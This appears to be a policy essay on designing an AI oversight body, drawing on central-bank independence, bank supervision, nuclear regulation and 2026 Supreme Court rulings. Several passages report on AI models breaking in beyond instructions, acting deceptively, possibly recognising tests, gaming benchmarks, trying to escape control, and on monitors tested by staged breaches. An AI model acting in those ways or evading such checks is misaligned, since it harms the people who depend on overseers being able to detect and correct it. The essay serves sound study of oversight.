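Candidates to run a central bank have usually given years of speeches about interest rates, and many have cast votes that outsiders can compare with later inflation. Candidates to run an AI overseer would instead have a record of papers, public warnings, and perhaps a job at a developer or a resignation from one. An academic risks very little by warning about AI, so her warnings are weak evidence of how she would act under pressure from several hundred angry businesses. A decision that required a personal sacrifice, such as giving up shares to leave a developer, is better evidence.

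Such records also don't separate how much harm a candidate expects from how heavily she weighs it. A pessimist who believes that the unsafe system would do harm of 18 will block it, and so will a strict official who correctly puts the harm at 12 but gives it 1.5 times the weight the public does. If better tests then convince everyone that the harm is 12, the pessimist will allow the system, as an ordinary official would, but the strict official will still block it. A government that appoints a known pessimist may therefore get a delegate who is strict only until the evidence comes in. Senators could try to tell the two apart by asking candidates to decide hypothetical cases in which the harms are given, though candidates would no doubt rehearse their answers.

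Rogoff needed to know only how much his central banker disliked inflation. AI poses several dangers, and guarding against them can require opposite decisions. An overseer worried about misuse will usually want few people to have the strongest models, while one worried about concentrated power will want several independent groups to have them, as Davidson and his colleagues do. If a developer wants to publish a powerful model for anyone to download, an overseer strict about misuse will forbid it, but one strict about concentrated power might welcome it. Even if the same people tend to have both worries, a developer can't predict their decision just from knowing that they are cautious. Congress could say which danger takes priority, but it would have to settle a disagreement about values that legislators may prefer to avoid.

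A board would reduce the risk of choosing the wrong person. Suppose senators aim for the middle of the range from 1.17 to 1.4, but misjudge each candidate's weight by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single appointee's weight falls inside the range about 44% of the time. On a seven-member board that decides by majority, the median member casts the deciding vote, and her weight falls inside the range about 80% of the time. This improvement requires the senators' mistakes to be independent. A president who filled all seven seats from the same circle would probably make much the same mistake seven times, so staggered terms would help here too.

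### A goal without a monthly figure

British inflation was 3.4% in December 2025, against a target of 2%. Bailey's annual report for 2026 gives that figure and forecasts inflation close to the target from April, so anyone could check a few months later whether he was right. Alan Taylor, a member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, calls the target "a clear yardstick for accountability".

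In a speech in April 2026, Bailey accepted that the time-inconsistency argument also applies in principle to the Bank's other main job, financial stability, because governments want safe banks but can be tempted to lower standards to get more lending and growth. But he called this kind of delegation "a less robust contract". No single number measures financial stability, the line between acceptable risk and danger is hard to draw, and success comes "when nothing happens". Because bank rules affect particular firms, those firms lobby more directly than anyone does over interest rates, and they lobby harder as the last crisis recedes.

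Bailey would like to tie both jobs to the value of money. Price stability protects what a pound will buy, and financial stability, he says, protects people's confidence that a pound in one bank account is worth the same as a pound in another. AI oversight has no obvious equivalent, because a break-in at a hospital and a secretly loyal military robot don't damage any single thing an overseer could promise to protect.

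A period without disasters reveals little about whether an overseer is good. Suppose a good overseer cuts the chance of a disaster from 4% a year to 1%, while a useless one leaves it at 4%, and the public initially considers the two equally likely. After ten years without a disaster, the public should be only 58% confident that its overseer is good. Reaching 95% would take 96 such years. By contrast, in the earlier model of monetary policy, where shocks have a standard deviation of two points, a single year of 1% inflation would make the public about 96% confident that it had the conservative delegate rather than the minister.

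METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, ran into this problem when reviewing Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It said it was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. METR was also concerned that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make good results less reassuring.

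Writing for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's next assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They again agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A statistics office would be in the same position if it reported 2% inflation without being sure that its survey would detect 10%. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

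### Substitutes for the inflation rate

An overseer could count incidents instead, but the count depends on how hard people look. Anthropic was late to find the fourth of its models' break-ins because its original search had missed a set of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. The company scanned roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. An overseer who wanted a low count would have a reason not to search so widely. The count would be more informative if the overseer set the search method in advance and graded incidents consistently. METR's June 2026 progress report does some of this grading by plotting how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond its instructions and how deceptive it was.

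Some failures don't produce an incident. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in a filter meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. If nobody exploited the gap, a count of incidents would be zero for the whole period.

With capability thresholds, an overseer wouldn't have to wait for something to go wrong. It could test models before release and require stricter safeguards for any that can do some dangerous thing. But a threshold turns a small difference in measurement into a large difference in what a company has to do, whereas it would matter little whether inflation was 1.97% or 2.03%. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast,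 Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the report called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but that catastrophic risk was still low. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also updated the threshold since its previous report. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but few people would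 be reassured by a central bank that could redact price data and redefine inflation.

The tests behind the thresholds are also becoming less useful. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by February 2026 Anthropic's models had done so well on most of the relevant tests that one finding about their abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has just taught its models to game the benchmarks.

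Banking offers a more promising substitute. Tucker (2020), in *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, proposes that a central bank's mandate for banking should include a standard for the resilience of the whole system that outsiders can monitor. Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks that committing to something vague is "hardly commitment at all". An AI overseer could measure a developer's resilience by staging, say, 200 fake breaches a year and publishing the share that the company's monitors catch. A fall from 90% to 80% would be too large to put down to chance, and people could see it without waiting for a disaster. Staged breaches are probably easier to catch than the real attempts of a capable AI system, so the score would overstate the strength of the company's defences, but it should still fall if they get worse.

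### Why she would keep to the task

Tucker thinks the work inspired by Kydland and Prescott never explained why anybody could be relied on to stick to a rule. His answer is esteem. If an official cares more about being respected by the public and her profession for fulfilling her mandate than about popularity or her next job, she is more likely to fulfill it than a politician facing an election. She doesn't need to dislike inflation more than other people do. For AI, this would make it less important to find an overseer who gives harm exactly the right weight, but even more important to measure results, because people can't admire her for results they can't see.

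Tucker draws on Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), which compares an appointed official who wants her peers to think she is capable with a politician who wants to be re-elected. Alesina and Tabellini favour the official for technical tasks where ability matters more than effort and where it is very uncertain whether the person in charge has that ability. AI oversight seems to meet both conditions. But in an earlier version of the paper they favoured politicians where society's preferences are uncertain, as they are about AI.

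Bad measurement weakens this case for appointing officials. In a simple version of the model, a result is the sum of ability, effort and luck, and the official's peers see only the total. If ability and luck vary equally, her peers attribute half of an unexpectedly good result to ability, so an extra unit of effort improves her reputation by half a unit. (They already allow for the effort they expect, so she has to work that hard to avoid seeming less able than she is.) If luck varies three times as much as ability, they attribute only a tenth to ability, and her incentive to work falls by 80%. The same change reduces a politician's incentive by about 55%. Whether a rare disaster happens during a single term is mostly luck, so an overseer whose peers judged her only by disasters would gain little from working hard and might even have a weaker incentive than a politician.

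It also matters whose esteem she wants. A central banker's peers are mostly economists and financiers who expect her to keep inflation low. Many of the people best able to judge an AI overseer work at AI developers or know people who do. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. That seems too quick as far as esteem is concerned, since many people in the industry are very worried about AI and might think less of a lenient evaluator. But people in the industry disagree so much about what a good overseer would do that wanting their respect could push her in almost any direction.

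Tucker also wants legislators to be able to explain what they have delegated. He expects most could say why low inflation is good, but doubts they could explain the "equilibrium real interest rate" that many monetary rules rely on. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* examines what happens when the gap in understanding gets much wider. If a central bank's reasoning is obscure, legislators can still question its governor, and if the answers are poor, politicians can eventually appoint someone else. These checks can make up for each other's weaknesses as long as legislators can judge the bank's performance, but they all fail together once legislators can't.

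That argument is about giving authority to a superintelligent AI system, and a human overseer would be far easier to question. But she would probably rely on AI to do much of her testing, as Anthropic relied on Claude to review those 9.2 million records. If neither she nor her staff could check the AI's work, a Senate committee would learn little by questioning her.

### The cost of too much caution

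An overseer who cares about her reputation has some reason to block too much, even if she gave harm the right weight at first. If she allows a dangerous system, there may be victims and an inquiry, but the people who would have been helped by a useful system she blocked may never find out.

People who worry about this often point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split those jobs in 1974 and gave the new commission only safety, which made it something like a conservative delegate by law. President Trump's May 2025 order to reform the commission gives the critics' main statistic. Companies completed 133 of the reactors that the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Critics argue that the commission worried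 about tiny doses of radiation while power companies burned coal, whose pollution kills people every year.

The commission's defenders blame economics for the decline. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly than companies had expected, borrowing became expensive, and companies cancelled many reactors they had on order. Since 2012 the commission has licensed more than a dozen new reactors, but companies have finished only two of them, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Critics can reply that strict rules made reactors expensive in the first place, and that nobody can count the designs that companies never submitted. Both sides are probably right about part of the decline, but after 50 years they still can't agree on how much of it each cause explains, which should worry anyone designing an AI overseer.

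In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to add to its mission statement that regulation shouldn't unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. In Rogoff's terms, Congress was lowering the weight the delegate puts on harm because it thought the original weight was too high. An AI law could include a similar clause from the start. It could also require the overseer to publish an estimate of what the public loses each time it blocks something, so that there would be a record of overcaution too.

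### An override in the open

A legislature that could overrule the overseer would have less need to find exactly the right person. In the flood-plain example, suppose she gives harm 1.5 times the weight the public does. The public would gain 2 if legislators overrode her block on the unsafe system, and 4 if they overrode her block on the system whose harm of 10 was unavoidable. Suppose also that overruling her takes legislators time and exposes them to blame if something goes wrong, a burden equivalent to 3. They would correct her mistake over the unavoidable harm but leave the unsafe system blocked, so the developer would still do the safety work. Her strictness would no longer have to stay below the upper limit of 1.4, and even an overseer who blocked everything would do, as long as legislators didn't tire of overruling her.

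This depends on the override being neither too easy nor too hard to use. If every other number in the example were a thousand times larger and legislators still lost 3 by overriding, they would release the unsafe system as well. High stakes therefore call for a harder override, such as a two-thirds vote. Legislators also have to be able to tell the two systems apart. *Cognitive Comparability* sensibly adds that an override shouldn't require more ability than its users have. Few legislators could interpret raw test results, but they could vote on a published statement of the harm the overseer expects and how much of it the developer could have prevented.

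Central banking has some precedents. Tucker notes that in the wars and financial crises of the 19th century, Britain broadly went off the gold standard only with Parliament's approval. Bailey (2026) emphasises in *The institutional form of independent central banks* that Parliament today sets the Bank of England's objectives and can amend its framework. The Bank of England Act 1998 also provides a quicker route for emergencies. The Treasury can give the Bank orders on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances", but it has to put the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. No government used this power in its first 25 years, which included the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic.

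The time limit guards against emergency powers becoming normal. *Cognitive Comparability* illustrates this danger with the dictators of ancient Rome, who had six months at most, though Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days. But a time limit works less well for releasing an AI system than for changing an interest rate. A central bank can raise the rate again once the order lapses. Within 28 days of an AI system's release, businesses may have reorganised their work around it, and if the developer has let people download it, nobody can take it back. Legislators who want to overrule an AI overseer's block should therefore have to vote before the release.

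## Whether protection from politicians also protects against developers

A president who wants an AI overseer to be more lenient can threaten to dismiss her. A developer can't do that, but it can offer her a job, choose what information she sees or persuade Congress to cut her budget. For-cause protection protects her only against the president's threat. If a developer has already won her over, the protection also stops a better president from replacing her.

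Lawyers have traditionally judged an agency's independence by its distance from the president. The usual marks are protection from removal without cause, several members instead of one head, and freedom from White House review of new rules. Barkow (2010), in *Insulating Agencies*, argues that this approach overlooks a common reason legislators make an agency independent, which is to keep an industry from capturing it. She thinks other features often matter just as much when a rich industry faces a scattered public. Gillian Metzger's review for Jotwell lists these features, including guaranteed funding, limits on officials taking industry jobs after they leave, and the ability to collect and publish information.

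### What each tool does

Most of these tools work mainly against one threat, and some make the other worse:

| Tool | Threat it mainly meets | What it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection | A president who dislikes her decisions | Keeps a captured overseer in office |
| Long terms | Elections and changes of government | Gives developers longer to win her over |
| Funding outside the annual budget | Congress, and developers who lobby it | Gives developers leverage if they can withhold the money |
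| Ban on later industry jobs | Developers | Makes experts harder to hire |
| Power to inspect | Developers | Gives a hostile president a way to harass a company |
| Public reporting | Both | Can help attackers, and may make her too cautious |

For-cause protection and long terms have a weaker record than their reputation suggests. In *The Independent Agency Myth*, Devins and Lewis (2023) conclude that independent agencies aren't especially expert, influential or independent, and partly blame party polarisation. ProMarket's *Agency Independence* summarises research by Cree Jones, Tyler Lindley and Thomas Smith, who found that limits on removal historically had surprisingly little effect on what agencies did, although polarisation has made those limits matter much more.

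Long terms also do little if officials leave early. Feinstein and Zaring (2024) warn that commissioners' shorter stays are eroding their agencies' insulation. A commissioner who plans to leave after three years of a seven-year term has to think about her next job almost from the start. A 14-year term could protect an overseer from developers as well as presidents if it were the last job she wanted, but few AI experts would want to spend 14 years away from research.

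Companies may welcome an agency that the president can't control. ProMarket also describes work by Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel, who found stock-market evidence that investors value this insulation. That fits the argument about hold-up, since investors want assurance that a new president won't suddenly change the terms. But if shareholders value the insulation, it is unlikely to be much of a defence against the companies they own.

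Whether guaranteed funding protects an agency from both politicians and developers depends on who runs the agency. Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a share of the Fed's income so that it wouldn't need money from the annual budget. In February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, who was also the president's budget director, requested no money from the Fed for the following quarter. A law for an AI overseer could require automatic payments and a minimum number of testers, but a head who opposed the agency's work could still give those testers very little to do.

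Bans on later industry jobs are expensive when the industry pays well. Suppose, with invented salaries, that a tester earns $200,000 a year and could earn $500,000 at a developer. A two-year ban costs her $600,000 if she spends those years in another job at her old salary. To compensate her over a four-year stint, the overseer would have to pay her an extra $150,000 a year. Limiting the ban to companies whose models she has tested wouldn't help much, because there are so few developers. Hiring testers from developers is less worrying than it looks, since they know what to ask for and depend less on what the company chooses to tell them.

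Inspection can uncover harm that a developer hides, which an overseer can't do just by being strict. In the flood-plain example, a developer that hid a quarter of the harm got its unsafe system past an overseer who weighed harm at 1.5 times the public's weight. Seeing the missing results would have helped her more than disliking harm more strongly. Inspection is also the only one of these tools that can reach an executive who never asks permission to release anything.

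Public reporting can counter pressure from both presidents and developers because both usually prefer to apply it in private. A public log of contacts, for example, would list calls from the White House and from developers. No official would log everything, but one who left out a call would have to explain why if others found out.

Bagley (2010), in *Agency Hygiene*, admires Barkow's advice but warns that an industry can sometimes capture even a well-designed agency, because good design doesn't reduce the industry's incentive to try. Capture is also hard to recognise. After a gas pipeline exploded in California in 2010 and killed seven people, critics questioned the diligence of the federal pipeline regulator. Bagley points out that capture was only one possible explanation. The regulator might have lacked legal powers, money or competent staff, or preventing every explosion might have cost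 too much. To tell whether capture was to blame, one has to know whether the regulator would have been tougher without pressure from the industry.

Bagley therefore wants a separate body inside the executive branch that would look for capture across the government and report on it, but have no power to act. He doesn't think the inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can do this alone. He calls them fiercely independent, but they mainly look for fraud, waste and abuse, and each concentrates on a single agency, so the new body would work alongside them. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so the new body would need protection from the president too.

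### Two supervisors for the same bank

Evidence from bank supervision comes unusually close to answering Bagley's question. Federal and state supervisors in the United States apply identical rules and take turns inspecting the same banks, at intervals fixed by law. They give each bank a confidential rating of its health. A bank can't choose which supervisor comes next, so a difference between consecutive ratings probably reflects the supervisor more than the bank. A simple comparison of banks under different supervisors would be misleading, because weak banks might seek out lenient supervisors.

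Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare federal and state supervisors in *Inconsistent Regulators*. Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings about twice as often. Seru, one of the team, adds in *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* that state supervisors partly offset these downgrades. Under federal supervision, banks also held more capital against losses and reported more bad loans and lower profits. Banks with relatively lenient state supervisors were more likely to get into severe trouble later, which suggests that federal supervisors weren't being needlessly strict.

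State supervisors objected to the study. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, one complaint was that two of the four economists worked in the Federal Reserve system and that nobody had consulted the states. The worry is reasonable, but the ratings are confidential, so the two academics needed colleagues with access to them.

In a 2012 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences among states. By 2013 they attributed the gap to how much supervisors cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as a cause, including the hope of later jobs at banks. Even without a bribe or a job offer, a state supervisor may go easy on a bank because local businesses borrow from it, which puts her in much the same position as the flood-plain official.

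This is a reason for AI oversight to spend more on testers and rely less on job bans, although developers can probably outbid a government by more than banks can. It also suggests that an overseer should be some distance from the economy that depends on the companies she inspects. Although an American AI overseer would be a federal official, she would be in the position of a state one, because AI investment accounts for so much of national growth. An overseer in a country without large developers could be stricter, but she could only keep a model out of her own market.

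The study doesn't isolate the effect of protection from politicians, because federal and state supervisors differ in several ways. Comparisons between countries come closer to isolating it. Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth (2020), in *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?*, recorded reforms to bank supervision in 43 countries from 1999 to 2019. According to Codera's *Regulatory and supervisory independence across the world*, their index covers how the supervisor's head gets and loses the job, how freely the agency sets technical rules, and whether it controls its own budget. Bank Underground's *Regulatory independence and financial stability* (2025) says the three researchers built a separate index partly because earlier studies had used central bank independence as a stand-in for supervisory independence.

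Reforms that made supervisors more independent were associated with fewer bad loans at banks. *The Impact of Central Bank Independence and Transparency on Banks' non-performing Loans* (Mamoon, Kwabi and colleagues) reports a similar result for central banks free of political interference across 39 countries.

Bad loans can mislead as a measure of supervision, because a strict supervisor makes banks report more of them. Suppose two banks have each made 100 loans, and six have gone bad at each. A strict supervisor makes the first bank report all six, while a lenient supervisor lets the second report three. The second bank looks twice as sound. Even if strict supervision later teaches the first bank to lend more carefully, so that only four of its loans go bad, it will still look worse than the second. The American results fit this, since banks reported more bad loans when the tougher supervisor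 was in charge.

A supervisor independent of politicians but captured by banks could therefore produce the same low figures as a good one. Hidden losses tend to come out eventually, so low figures over 20 years more likely mean that independence made banks sounder. But there is much better evidence on whether independence is associated with healthy-looking banks than on whether it keeps bankers' influence out.

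Having two supervisors may itself protect against capture. Fraccaroli's *Supervisory Governance, Capture and Non-Performing Loans* gives the theoretical argument that capturing two supervisors costs more than capturing one. But in data on 116 countries from 1970 to 2016, Fraccaroli found that it made no significant difference by itself whether the central bank, a separate agency or both supervised banks.

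An AI overseer could still copy the American rotation. Suppose a lenient team finds a hidden flaw on 20% of its visits and a strict team on 40%. Two visits by the lenient team would find the flaw 36% of the time, and one visit by each team 52% of the time. The larger benefit is that outsiders could compare the two teams' results on the same developer. Without the rotation, researchers would have found it much harder to show that state bank supervisors were lenient.

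### Two rulings on the same day

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases that limit how far Congress can protect an AI overseer from the president. One of them, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. President Trump dismissed her in March 2025 because keeping her was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he didn't accuse her of any of these.

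The Court held, by six votes to three, that this protection was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to voters for how officials use it and must therefore be able to dismiss them. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC's protection.

Roberts identified three of the FTC's powers as executive: making rules with the force of law, investigating companies and ruling on their cases itself, and suing them for penalties. An AI overseer who set testing requirements and punished developers for ignoring them would be exercising the same kind of power. A power to block models would almost certainly count as executive too.

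Roberts also doubted that independence from the president means independence from politics, since it often leaves an agency more subservient to Congress. Whatever one thinks of the constitutional argument, this is a good point about AI, because developers lobby Congress heavily and may find it easier to influence an overseer who needs legislators' approval more than the president's.

In August 2025, President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, citing allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage documents before joining the Fed. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four not to let him remove her while the case continued, because he hadn't given her proper notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. The Court didn't decide whether the allegations were true, and he may try again.

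The Court also said that "cause" sets a substantial threshold. Judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether the president just wants a more congenial replacement. Otherwise, Roberts wrote, a governor would know that any past misstep could become a pretext for removal, and this would weigh on her when she voted.

### Why the Fed is different

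Some of Roberts's account resembles Kydland and Prescott's argument. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. Roberts writes that Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands" by giving someone else the power to create money. This is a plausible case of time inconsistency. Once soldiers and suppliers had accepted the currency, a government short of money could gain by printing more, and people who expected this would refuse to accept the currency.

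Roberts also quotes Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, who feared that even a suspicion of political control would ruin a national bank's credit. Hamilton's point is about expectations, so it fits the textbook time-inconsistency argument fairly well. But Roberts also says that governments often prefer brief gains to long-term growth, which is short-sightedness. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion makes a similar point about politicians who respond to voters' immediate interests. The opinions mix the two problems, much as popular arguments for central bank independence do.

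The legal exception rests on history. In 1791 and 1816, Congress chartered national banks that the president didn't control, and the Court treats the Fed as their successor. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) likewise describes the exception as narrow and based on a historical tradition of independent monetary policy. The economic reasoning helps explain why the founders started this tradition, but the Court didn't say that a similar commitment problem would qualify another agency.

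Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, denied that the history supports the exception. He argued that the early banks had no governmental power and didn't officially set monetary policy, whereas the Fed's Board writes rules for banks and fines them. Roberts replied that a tradition can develop as long as its principle stays the same, and that the principle here is that monetary policy should be free of political interference. Thomas has a point about how different the institutions were. But the government hadn't challenged the Fed's protection, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that even temporary doubt about it could cause turmoil in the economy.

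### Whether an AI overseer could qualify

An AI overseer could not plausibly claim a tradition going back to 1791. Congress might try to get around this by giving the job to the Fed, but the Court said in a footnote that it was not suggesting Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". AI oversight is far removed from monetary policy, except perhaps where a model threatens the payment system.

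Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* notes that it is also unclear how much of the Fed's existing work outside monetary policy the exception covers. Even inside the Fed, then, bank supervision, the part of that work most like AI oversight, may be less protected than interest-rate decisions.

In *Slaughter*, however, the Court distinguished the power to sue from powers of "an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. A body that tested models and published the results, but couldn't punish anyone, might therefore be able to keep for-cause protection. It would still need access to the companies. If a developer refused access, the refusal would be public, but the testers might have to ask the Justice Department, which the president controls, to enforce the law.

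The ruling also concerns only the federal government, so a state could protect its own AI overseer from its governor, though the banking evidence is a reason for caution. California is home to many of the largest developers, and members of Congress from the state opposed SB 1047 because of its effect on the local innovation economy. A state with many customers and few developers would probably oversee developers more strictly.

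Without for-cause protection, only the political damage from dismissing a conservative delegate deters a president from doing so. If that damage were as great as what legislators suffered for an override in the flood-plain example, he would not interfere with her decision on the unsafe system and would step in only over the system whose harm was unavoidable.

Dismissal is much cruder than a well-designed override that reverses one decision, because it also removes the overseer from every later one, and her successor will know why she was dismissed. A president can also dismiss her for reasons that have nothing to do with the public's interests, such as a friendship with a developer's chief executive.

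Other protections could make up for part of the loss. AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* suggests clearer statutes, stricter transparency and procedure, and rules that nobody can change for a set period. Congress could, for example, forbid developers to release an advanced model until 30 days after the overseer publishes its test results. A president could replace the overseer but couldn't legally waive the waiting period. Such a rule would be hard to write well while the science of testing is unsettled, and a president might still decline to enforce it.

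### What the 2026 proposals guard against

After *Slaughter*, anyone designing an American AI overseer has to choose between giving it the power to block models and protecting it from the president. The proposals that followed the June curbs on Anthropic differ on this choice, mainly because they are designed to address different threats.

The three bills before Congress are mostly about developers. According to Hashim and his colleagues, all three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. These measures would be strong tools against a company that hides its test results.

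But the president can fire the Commerce Secretary, whose department also issued the June export controls. These bills would give a president more power than he has now to spare a friendly developer or punish an unfriendly one. The damage would be limited because none of the bills would override stronger state laws, so a developer that had won over the federal government might still have to deal with the state governments of New York or California.

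The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a commission, the traditional way to keep one person from having so much control. Commissions usually have several members with staggered terms, often from both parties. Since *Slaughter*, however, a president no longer needs a reason to dismiss members of a commission with powers like the FTC's, and can remove those from the other party, as President Trump did at the FTC. A president might still hesitate to dismiss five people at once.

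A commission with several members is still useful against developers. A company has to win over three of five commissioners instead of one administrator, and a commissioner who disagrees can publish her objections. Lawmakers adopted this structure partly to limit presidents, but for AI oversight, its main value may now be in resisting the industry.

The industry-funded body that Demis Hassabis backs, and that the Treasury has been developing, is meant to address a different worry, that governments pay too little to attract good testers and can't keep up with the technology. A body outside the civil service could pay closer to industry salaries. The banking study supports this part of the case, because staffing and funding explained some of the leniency it found.

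The main objection is that this body would resemble the rating agencies before 2008. Supporters can reply that an issuer of securities could take its business to another agency, whereas every developer would have to pay this body and none could choose its tester. That answers the worst of the problem if a law sets the payments and keeps developers from choosing the board, but the board's public members could still gradually adopt the industry's views.

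The Fed's structure offers some support for involving industry, since commercial banks own its twelve regional Reserve Banks, whose presidents help set interest rates. But copying this arrangement for AI oversight would be a mistake, because developers, unlike the bankers Posen describes, mostly want a lenient overseer.

An industry-funded body may not be protected from the president either. FINRA, the example it would follow, works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency whose members the president can presumably now dismiss. If a similar body for AI could block a model, some federal official would probably have to approve the decision. Developers could then influence the overseer through its board, and the president could influence it through that official.

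Gadinis considers the president the greater danger and wants a private standards board, whose members no president could dismiss, instead of an agency. But a board that only writes standards can't block anything, so it depends on customers, insurers and courts to insist that developers follow them. This might work for ordinary commercial products, where a developer wants to reassure buyers. It would do very little about an executive who keeps his best system for himself. It also wouldn't have prevented the June curbs, since the government could still have used export law.

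None of these designs deals well with both threats, but Congress could combine parts of them. Protected investigators would test models and publish their findings, and a separate official whom the president could dismiss would decide whether to block a release. A president who wanted a dangerous model on the market would have to contradict a public estimate of the harm. A developer would have to mislead the investigators as well as persuade the official. The arrangement relies on voters caring about the estimate and on courts accepting that the investigators don't exercise executive power.

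### The European Commission as overseer

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and runs much of the EU's administration, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models itself. The EU hasn't created a separate overseer for the most capable ones. The EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can remove them only by dismissing the whole Commission with a two-thirds vote. A prime minister who dislikes a decision about a model therefore can't simply replace the person who made it.

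The Commission is much less protected from its own politics. It is responsible for European competitiveness as well as enforcement, and in November 2025 it proposed delaying rules that it had insisted on in July. Its dual role resembles that of the old US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Commission set up its AI Office by its own decision in 2024 and could reorganise it without asking national governments. The European Central Bank's independence is set out in the EU treaties, which can be changed only if every member state agrees.

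On the other hand, most developers of the most capable models are American, so the Commission has some of the distance that made federal bank supervisors stricter. Blocking one of their models would still hurt European businesses that use it, but few of the lost jobs and little of the lost investment would be in Europe. That distance would shrink if a European developer such as Mistral caught up, because the Commission would then be supervising a company it also wanted to succeed.
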